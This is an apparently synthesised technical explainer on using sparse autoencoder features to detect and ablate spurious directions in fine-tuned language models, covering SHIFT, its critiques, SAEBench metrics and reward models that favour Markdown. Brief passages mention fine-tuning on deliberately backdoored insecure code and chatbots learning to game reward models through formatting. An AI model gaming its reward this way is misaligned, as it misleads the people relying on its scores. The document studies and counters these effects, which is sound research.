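# Using sparse autoencoder features to find and remove spurious directions in fine-tuned language models

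## Activations, features and what it means to remove a direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a short list of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic, a language or a tone. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models. If a model learns an unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, they can use an SAE to look for the part of the internal state that carries the behaviour and try to remove that part. How well this works depends on what "part" and "remove" mean, and defining both takes a little linear algebra.

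A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and thousands in large models. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. The reading of an activation along a direction is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Much of the research assumes that models store properties of the text as directions, so that a larger reading along the "French" direction means the later layers process the text as more French.

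Fine-tuning continues the training of a model, already trained on a huge body of text, on a smaller data set chosen for some purpose. The model learns the task from the smaller set, along with whatever else the examples have in common. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this unintended learning to the way people assemble the data. One of its examples is a set of programs that GPT-4o wrote when instructed to hide security holes as a malicious programmer would. Every program demonstrates both insecure coding and a malicious manner, so nothing in the data separates the two.

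### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives a typical version:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

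$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, weighted by $\lambda$, and pushes most strengths to exactly zero. It also shrinks the strengths that should stay, which is one reason newer designs drop this penalty and either keep only the $k$ largest strengths or learn a threshold for each feature.

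No words enter into any of this. The SAE trains on activations alone, and a label comes later, from whoever inspects the feature.

Written out for a single activation, the result is a sum. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the form

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ (a column of the decoder matrix, scaled to length one), $f_i(x)$ its strength on this token, $b$ a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ the reconstruction error. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M have 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. That makes 32,768 directions for a vector of 512 numbers, with only a few of them active on a given token. The error accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. It can hold anything, including part of the habit one is looking for.

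The word "feature" can mean either a direction that an SAE learns or a concept that the model supposedly represents. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls the learned directions "latents" to keep the two meanings separate. Most papers distinguish them less carefully, but a unit of the SAE is not the same as the property it seems to track.

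### Why the dictionary is not a basis

An SAE's dictionary has far too many directions to be a basis in the strict sense, though people sometimes call it a "feature basis". A basis of a 512-dimensional space has exactly 512 independent vectors, and every point in the space has exactly one list of coordinates in that basis. With 32,768 directions, infinitely many combinations add up to the same activation. The encoder computes one of them, and a second SAE trained on the same model may well compute another. The strengths are also partly a matter of convention, since doubling a direction's length and halving its strength leaves the sum unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating an SAE's output as the one true set of features. The dictionary also fails to reach some of the points it should, which is why there is an error term.

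Overlap is the more troublesome departure from a basis. When axes are perpendicular, a dot product recovers each coordinate exactly, but 512 dimensions have room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that stores more properties than that must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up every active feature that overlaps with it. The survey also shows why the encoder's ReLU is useful. When two features share a single dimension, a purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rarely the features occur, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it once they are rare enough.

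With $F$ directions in $d$ dimensions, and each feature's own reading scaled to one, the average squared cross-talk between features is at least $(F-d)/(d(F-1))$. For the Pythia dictionary this minimum is about 0.0019, or a typical cross-talk of 0.044 per pair, which is small but adds up when several features are active together. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, computed how far 40 released decoder matrices, 24 of them from SAEs, lie above this minimum. Random directions lie almost exactly on it. All 40 matrices were higher, by between 0.6 and 20 per cent, whereas SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model were within one per cent of it. So the extra overlap comes from what the model has learned, and anyone removing a direction should not assume that its overlap with other directions is accidental.

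### What makes a cue spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 65 papers closely and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not have used it, or because it did harm.

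One of these grounds can apply without the others. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so the link between them is spurious in the statistician's sense, but someone could still use it to predict tides. By contrast, everyone would count it as a failure that a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to rely on a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image in a slightly different spot at each hospital.

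The failures all conflict with what somebody intended. A spurious cue is a signal that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the trainer did not mean the model to use. A spurious direction is a direction in activation space that carries such a cue. Work on fine-tuned chat models also uses "spurious direction" for a direction that carries an unintended behaviour, such as the malicious manner in the insecure programs.

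Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes features that track which language a text is in. One group of researchers deletes these features so that a search engine will match documents by meaning across languages, while another strengthens them so that a chatbot will answer in the language its operator wants.

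This also means that better statistics on the same data will not always help. Marks and colleagues stress that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended the model to use it, even if it predicts the training labels perfectly. When the cue and the task agree on every example, nothing in the data distinguishes them, so somebody has to supply that distinction from outside.

### Four steps

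SAE features are attractive here because a person can inspect them and make that judgement. Most experiments on spurious directions have four steps: rank the features, test their effect, label them, and remove them. The order varies, and some papers merge two steps or skip one.

A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features has too many to inspect by hand, so researchers rank them first. They score each feature, for instance by how much its average strength changed during fine-tuning (model diffing) or by a gradient-based estimate of its contribution to the output (attribution), and keep the top few dozen.

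Researchers test a feature's effect by changing it while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. They need a comparison because almost any damage to an activation changes something. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which Gemma-2-2B had to find trigger words in a jumble and give the matching label. On examples that the model had originally got right, switching off nine selected features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while switching off nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

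Even a clean result of this kind can mislead about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues adapt an argument by Makelov and co-authors into an example with three numbers. The activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and the later layers add the second and third numbers, giving outputs of 1 and 0. Copying A's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into B changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, matching A's. But the edit does not change the third number, which normally produces the difference between the outputs. Instead, it uses the difference in the first number, which the later layers do not use, to change the second, which is normally 0.

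To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is strongest, often looks at the words whose probability changes with it, and writes a short description. This description is a hypothesis and can be wrong. When the spurious cue and the task agree throughout the training data, labeling is also the only step where anyone can tell cue features from task features, because both kinds can appear useful when people rank and test features on that data.

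The last step is to remove the direction and check that the unwanted behaviour has gone and the wanted behaviour remains. Marks and colleagues call their version SHIFT and add an optional round of retraining to repair any damage from the removal. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark based on SHIFT, in which the tester switches off the features that encode the spurious signal and scores the classifier on balanced data, where the signal no longer helps.

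### Steering, ablation and projection

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative one weakens it. The amount added is usually the same for every token, whether or not the feature was active there.

Ablation is more selective, because it starts from the feature's measured strength. Zero ablation sets that strength to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average $\bar{f}_i$ over some set of texts:

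$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,v_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x - \big(f_i(x) - \bar{f}_i\big)\,v_i$$

Both formulas leave the reconstruction error unchanged. A cruder method replaces $x$ with the decoder's output, which discards the error, so the model may behave differently even when no feature is changed. An easy check is to run the model without changing any features, since it should then behave exactly as before.

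The choice between zero and the mean matters because zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and may not be neutral. Mean ablation keeps the model nearer its usual range. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), it deletes only the information that varies across the chosen texts and preserves what is constant. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested replacement values on whole model components rather than SAE features. When everything outside a selected set of components was replaced with zero, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the replacement was a value from another input. Zero is probably a safer choice for an SAE feature, which is off on most tokens. But if a feature is on throughout the texts under study, zero ablation removes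 it, while mean ablation holds it at its average value.

Either way, the change at the edited layer lies along $v_i$. Its effect on the output can vary, because later layers process the change together with the rest of the context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the output.

Projection ignores the SAE's strengths and works on the direction itself:

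$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Afterwards the reading along $v$ is exactly zero, whichever features had contributed to it.

If the features were perpendicular, zero ablation and projection would give the same result, except that zero ablation would leave any component of the constant and the error along the removed direction. When two features overlap, the methods can give different results even without a constant or an error. Suppose feature 1 represents the task, with direction $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and strength 2, and feature 2 represents the spurious cue, with direction $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and strength 1. With no constant and no error, the activation is $x = 2v_1 + 1v_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$.

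| | Activation | Reading along $v_1$ | Reading along $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Feature 2 subtracted | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| $v_2$ projected out | (1.28, −0.96) | 1.28 | 0 |

Subtracting feature 2's contribution leaves only feature 1's, so an ideal encoder would now assign feature 2 a value of zero. But the activation still has a component of 1.2 along $v_2$, because feature 1's direction is partly aligned with $v_2$. A later layer that takes its input along $v_2$ still receives more than half of the original signal. That signal now depends only on the task feature, but it still predicts the cue well in data where task and cue go together.

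Projecting out $v_2$ reduces the reading along $v_2$ to zero, but it also damages the task. The reading along $v_1$ falls from 2.6 to 1.28, which is less than the 2 that feature 1 contributed alone. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, give the general rule that if two directions have a dot product of $\rho$, projecting out one leaves a share $1 - \rho^2$ of the other's squared length. Feature 1's contribution to the reading along $v_1$ is reduced to the same share, here 0.64, which gives 2 × 0.64 = 1.28. In the extreme case, the two features point in opposite directions and projection deletes both. Samanta and colleagues built 30 toy networks with such a pair, and removing one feature's direction raised the error on the other from 0.020 to 0.046.

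A slanted projection can preserve task performance better because it sends $v_2$ to zero and leaves $v_1$ unchanged. In the example, it gives (2, 0), the same result as the subtraction. But it has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 here and about 7 for directions with a dot product of 0.99.

In real data, a tool that erases gender from CVs can easily erase evidence about the applicant's profession too. To avoid this, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, design a slanted projection that prevents every linear classifier from predicting the unwanted concept while keeping the covariance with the task label intact. They also prove that the slant makes no difference if someone then retrains a linear classifier on the result without regularisation. It matters when the later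 layers stay frozen, as they usually do when researchers edit features in a running model.

"Removing a feature" can therefore mean subtracting the contribution that an SAE attributes to it or making its direction unreadable, and evidence that a method does one does not show that it does the other. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prefer to do neither. They argue that the original model may use the direction for legitimate purposes, so the goal should be to prevent fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more.

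The disappearance of a behaviour also doesn't show whether anything has been removed. Samanta and colleagues trained toy networks to stop reporting one feature while keeping the part that encodes the input fixed. The detection score for that feature fell to 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the bias of the silenced output, raised the score to 0.815. When the encoding part could also change during the suppression, at the same learning rate, restoring the bias recovered nothing.

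## A biography classifier that used gender to predict profession

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) was an early attempt to carry out all four steps on one task. Marks and colleagues built a classifier with a known flaw, then tried to repair it without labelled data that exposed the flaw.

### A classifier on top of a frozen model

Bias in Bios is a collection of short professional biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues drew two sets from it. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so classifying its biographies by gender or by profession would sort them identically. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained a classifier on the ambiguous set and tested it on the balanced one. The challenge was to get it to predict profession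 well without any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses.

The classifier was a very small logistic regression that used activations from Pythia-70M. The researchers ran each biography through the language model and averaged the activations at the end of its second-to-last layer over all the tokens. From this average, the regression computed the probability that the person was a nurse. Training adjusted only the regression's weights, roughly one for each of the 512 entries in the activation. The language model's own weights stayed frozen, even in the later round of retraining. The regression therefore learned which of the model's existing directions to use, whereas fine-tuning in the usual sense would have updated the language model and could also have changed the directions.

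On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. The same answer matches both labels for male professors and female nurses, but for female professors and male nurses, every answer matches one label and not the other. Because the groups are of equal size, the two accuracies add up to 50 plus the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, which was therefore 99.3 per cent. That leaves an accuracy of 24.5 per cent on the profession of female professors and male nurses, so when gender and profession conflicted, the classifier's answer matched gender about three times in four.

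### Ranking features by indirect effect

Each layer of Pythia-70M has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Marks and colleagues had an SAE for each block's output and for the residual stream at every layer, plus one for the embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer. Five layers precede the classifier, so there were 16 SAEs, with about half a million features in total.

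They ranked the features by indirect effect, which is the change in some measure of the output when an experimenter sets one feature to a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run on from there. The measure here was the classifier's loss, $m = -\log C(y|x)$, where $C(y|x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct label $y$ for biography $x$. For a feature with strength $a$, and zero as the chosen value,

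$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

The "do" marks a value the experimenter sets. A positive effect means the loss rises without the feature, so the feature was helping.

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every feature on every biography. Attribution patching instead estimates it by multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature by the change in the feature's activation, $-a$. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the features at once.

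This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the feature is reduced to zero, and often it doesn't. Suppose the classifier's probability for the correct label is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the feature's strength, and $a = 4$. The loss is 0.018, and with the feature at zero it would be 0.693, so the true effect is 0.675. At strength 4 the classifier is almost certain, and the slope is only −0.018. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effect as 4 × 0.018, or about 0.07, which is roughly a tenth of the true value.

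Integrated gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues used, averages the slope at $N$ evenly spaced points along the way:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}}(m; a; x) = -a \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{ka/N}$$

Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$, which gives an estimate of 0.77 in the example. This is somewhat high but close enough for a ranking. Integrated gradients takes more computation than attribution patching because each point needs its own gradient. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, they compared both estimates with exact effects. Attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated the effects in the earliest parts of the model, where integrated gradients did clearly better.

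For each feature, they added up the effects over all the tokens of a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average was above 0.1 or below −0.1. A later section covers scores of this kind in fine-tuned models. Other methods can produce a shortlist with less computation. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict the label from the feature strengths, using a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. This needs no backward passes, and they report accuracy comparable to SHIFT's with much less computation.

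### Sorting 67 features by hand

The ranking could not separate gender features from profession features, so Marks and colleagues labelled all 67 features by hand, using passages from The Pile, a large general collection of text. One feature in the fourth attention block responded to words about women in biographies and raised the probability of "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN", "nurse" and other nursing words, and they kept it. Many of the 67 detected gendered pronouns or names. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task and kept 12.

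These features were unusually easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers to describe features and rate how interpretable they were from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen SAE features and 36.0 for the 30 neurons (single entries of the model's internal vectors) with the largest effects. The volunteers were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

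They then set the 55 features to zero whenever the model ran. As an optional last step, they retrained the logistic regression on the same ambiguous set, using activations from the ablated model.

### What the ablation achieved

Marks and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, where they shortlisted 46 features and removed 43. The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced set. An ideal profession classifier would score 50 on gender. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

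| | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
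| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set, where gender does not help predict profession. With retraining, SHIFT came within three points of the oracle on every measure for both models. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the choice of features.

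A skyline is a comparison that uses information the method itself doesn't have. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the features on the shortlist that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablated as many of them as they had removed by hand. On Pythia this gave the same profession accuracy as SHIFT, so human judgement worked about as well as gender labels would have. The table also shows a much higher worst-group accuracy for SHIFT, 76.0 against 62.9, but that gap may not be reliable. If the four groups are equal in size, the skyline's profession accuracy of 88.5 and gender accuracy of 54.3 imply that no group scored below about 68, so either the groups were not quite equal or one of the numbers is wrong.

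The neuron skyline, the same test run on neurons, did much worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession, so removing them takes away some of the information the classifier uses for both. They had planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons but gave up because they could not interpret enough neurons to decide which to remove.

The concept bottleneck, a method adapted from work on medical images, is a stronger alternative to SHIFT because it also needs no balanced data. It uses 20 words that should matter for the task, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measures how closely the model's activation for a biography aligns with its activation for each word. The classifier sees only those 20 numbers. On Gemma, the method scored 14 points higher than SHIFT without retraining and about five points lower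 than SHIFT with retraining. It requires someone to list what is relevant in advance, whereas SHIFT relies on them to recognise what is irrelevant when they see it.

Gemma shows why retraining matters. The original classifier's results imply that ablation cut its accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.6 to 77.5 per cent. Evidently, either the 43 features also carried some of the profession signal, or the old regression weights no longer suited the altered activations. Retraining raised accuracy on this group to 97.4 per cent without restoring the gender bias. It also tested the removal, because gender was still a perfect predictor in the training data and the classifier could have relearned it from whatever the ablation left behind. The classifier used profession instead, so gender had become the harder signal to use, though it may still have been present.

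The Gemma test was less strict than the Pythia test in one respect, because Marks and colleagues chose the classifier's layer using information that only the balanced set could provide. Several of Gemma's layers would have worked equally well, and they chose the one where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. This choice may have made the bias look more typical than it is.

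### Was the task too easy?

The strongest objection comes from critics who reran the Pythia experiment on the biographies and ablated only the 10 features, out of the 55, that belonged to the embedding SAE. An embedding depends only on the token, so a feature there amounts to a weighted list of words. Ablating those 10 features raised profession accuracy to 85.6 per cent and worst-group accuracy to 72.3 per cent, most of what SHIFT had achieved with all 55. Ablating the 45 features from the rest of the model gave 84 per cent overall, but only 58.5 per cent in the worst group.

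*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same pattern. The biased classifier started at 59 per cent. Ablation raised this to 88 per cent with all the SAEs, 86 with the embedding SAE alone, and 84 with all but the embedding SAE.

If removing a list of words accounts for most of the improvement, one can delete the words without using an SAE. The critics removed pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the ambiguous set. Using activations from an early layer of Pythia, it scored 93.7 per cent on the balanced set and 89.2 per cent in the worst group, both slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. At the layer used in the original experiment, it scored only 86.5 per cent. A classifier trained only on averaged embeddings from a different model, without any of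 that model's layers, reached 92.7 per cent, again with the gendered words removed. Telling nurses from professors depends largely on which words appear, so averaging over all the tokens works well.

The experiment shows that ablating hand-picked features can stop a linear classifier from using a cue, even when the classifier is retrained on data full of that cue. This might well have failed. But despite what the table suggests, the experiment doesn't show that SAE features have any advantage over a much simpler method. A later section compares them with several such methods.

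### Separating two cues without data that separates them

Defenders of SHIFT accept the result about deleted words but argue that the method was built for a different purpose. They say anyone who reads the ambiguous set would suspect that the classifier uses gender, and that the hard part is getting it to use profession instead when every labelled example fits both. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all other methods for removing spurious cues need some labelled examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. SHIFT replaces those examples with a judgement about what each feature means.

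Deleting words meets the same condition, so it is a fair baseline here. However, it requires someone to know the cue already, and the cue must be in particular words. Inspecting the features can reveal a cue that nobody thought to list, and a feature need not correspond to a fixed set of words.

It is unclear whether SHIFT would work where a word list fails. If ablating the 55 features is only a roundabout way of deleting gendered words, both methods will fail on the same tasks. Some results are mildly encouraging. The Gemma experiment used no embedding SAE and still came close to the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues got Pythia to 90 per cent with a single SAE of a newer design at the classifier's own layer. But a feature deep in a model can still do little more than detect pronouns, so a proper test would need a cue that no word list captures.

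The experiment also may not have kept strictly to its own rules. The SAEs and the passages used for inspection both came from The Pile, which is broad enough to contain many female professors and male nurses. The researchers used no labels from it, but it gave them text in which gender and profession were not perfectly correlated. This probably mattered little. If they had seen only the ambiguous biographies, they could not have ruled out that a feature responds to "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but few people would take that possibility seriously. Ruling out the alternatives could be much harder with subtler features.

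A more practical objection is that anyone prepared to train SAEs and read through dozens of features could put the same effort into collecting better data. That is plainly true for nurses and professors, but Marks and colleagues have harder cases in mind, particularly models trained on human approval. In those cases, good answers and approved answers differ only on questions the human can't judge, and nobody can reliably label those. If such cases are common, there are few alternatives to a method that works without those labels.

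They are also the cases where features are likely to be hardest to label. A feature that tracks whether a claim is true and a feature that tracks whether an expert would believe it will respond to nearly the same passages, so reading those passages will not show which is which. The ambiguity in the classifier would then remain in its features and be no easier to resolve. Gender features were easier to label, since hardly anyone would misread a feature that promotes "née".

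### Replacing the human judge

Judging features by hand is slow, and people may disagree. Karvonen and colleagues, a group that includes two of SHIFT's inventors, automated the procedure and used it to score SAEs. Ablating an SAE's gender features should repair the classifier if the SAE separates gender cleanly from profession, but will help less if its features mix the two.

They placed the SAE at the same layer as the classifier, which makes ranking simple. The effect of feature $i$ on the classifier's output is just its strength multiplied by the dot product of its direction $v_i$ with the classifier's weights $P$. Its score for a concept is

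$$I_i = (v_i \cdot P)\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\big)$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ is the feature's average strength on texts with the concept and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ its average on texts without it. The subtraction keeps features that are equally active everywhere from rising to the top.

Karvonen and colleagues handed the labelling to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they gave the model five passages where the feature was strong and the words that the feature promoted most. The model then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept, such as gender or nursing. The procedure ablates high-ranking features that the model rates as unrelated to the intended concept. The researchers compared the model's ratings with their own on 60 examples and adjusted the instructions where the ratings differed. Final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa,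 was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate at best, and it comes from the same examples they used to adjust the instructions. The model also tended to give a 0 to related features, so the researchers treated any feature scoring 1 or more as related.

The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\mathrm{SHIFT}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

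Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept. The original Pythia experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, without retraining.

Karvonen and colleagues added other pairs of cues, including a set of Amazon reviews in which the product category correlates with the reviewer's opinion. Their results also show that the cue a classifier learns depends heavily on small details of training. Their classifiers on Pythia relied mostly on gender, as in the original experiment. On Gemma they relied mostly on profession, so the researchers had to treat profession as the unwanted cue and ablate it to improve the prediction of gender. With a large batch size (the number of examples processed before each update of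 the weights), gender accuracy on Gemma fell below 55 per cent, which shows that the same ambiguous biographies can also produce a nearly unbiased classifier.

They also tried a version without a language-model judge, which trains a second classifier to predict the spurious cue and ablates the features that contribute most to its predictions. Scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81, and the version without it runs in seconds. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, adopted this version as Spurious Correlation Removal, partly to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the standard setting ablates 10 features.

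But training a classifier for the spurious cue requires labels for that cue. The benchmark therefore uses labels to choose features, which the original experiment did only for its feature skyline. It leaves out choosing features without those labels, the step that SHIFT's defenders consider its main contribution. A good score is evidence that an SAE's features separate two known concepts, but not that a person or a language model could have picked out the right features without the labels.

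Spurious Correlation Removal also needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide, which most data sets don't offer. For these, Karvonen and colleagues devised a second metric, targeted probe perturbation, which needs only texts sorted into several classes. It starts by training a separate yes-or-no classifier, or probe, for each class, such as one for nurses and one for dentists. It then ablates the features that contribute most to one probe and checks whether the damage stays there. In the form that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes, the score for class $i$ is

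$$S_i = (A_i - A_{i,i}) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

where $m$ is the number of classes, $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the features chosen for class $i$ are gone. If the nurse probe falls from 95 to 60 per cent and the others lose 3 points on average, the score is 0.32.

Newer SAE designs scored higher than the original on both metrics, and scores generally rose as an SAE's training went on. But without the language-model judge, an SAE with random, untrained weights did fairly well on targeted probe perturbation for Gemma. About 9,000 of its features were active on a typical token, far more than the 2,304 numbers in the activation, and Karvonen and colleagues think this density explains the score. With so many random directions, some will lie close to the direction a probe uses, and ablating those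 can damage one probe more than the rest even though people can't interpret the features.

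## Reward models that prefer well-formatted answers

Unlike the biography classifier, which sat on top of a language model with fixed weights, a reward model is made by fine-tuning the language model itself. It scores responses to prompts, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. If a cue raises the score without improving the answer, a chatbot trained on the score will learn to produce the cue. Formatting is one such cue, as many reward models score responses higher for using Markdown, a notation that uses asterisks for bold text, hash signs for headings and dashes for lists.

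### How formatting gets into the score

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. Training makes this loss small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Anything that tends to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's lowers the loss. If annotators choose formatted responses more often than not, giving higher scores to formatted responses lowers the loss.

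*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the data behind several open reward models and found that when only one of the two responses used a list, annotators picked it 65.5 per cent of the time. On new pairs, rewritten to differ mainly in structure, preference models picked the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time. People who judged the new pairs mostly preferred structure too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of them, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. A list is often easier to read, so credit for structure is spurious only where it outweighs something the trainer cares about more, such as correctness.

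A reward model can learn to prefer formatted answers from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example with bold text from a preference data set and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers identical except for bold text, the model preferred the one with bold text 57.5 per cent of the time. When they added pairs that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 88 per cent. They point out that a chatbot in training can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its answers, so training tends to amplify the bias.

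Even a small bonus for style can outweigh correctness, because the penalty for an error can be tiny. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, and adding a clause to the end of the wrong answer raised it to 4.66. This example involves length, but a bonus for Markdown can outweigh correctness in the same way.

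RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has three versions of a right answer and three of a wrong answer for each prompt: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on Normal, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style on Hard. Only one of the three Hard comparisons differs in Markdown alone. The other two differ in length, so Hard accuracy does not measure formatting bias alone.

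### Finding the formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, look for the SAE features that respond to Markdown and switch them off while the reward model runs. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to write questions with Markdown answers, then copy each answer without the markup, keeping the wording unchanged. After filtering, they kept 500 pairs, split equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. The wording does not always match exactly. In their sample pair, about planning a surprise party, the plain version omits the heading "Planning Tips".

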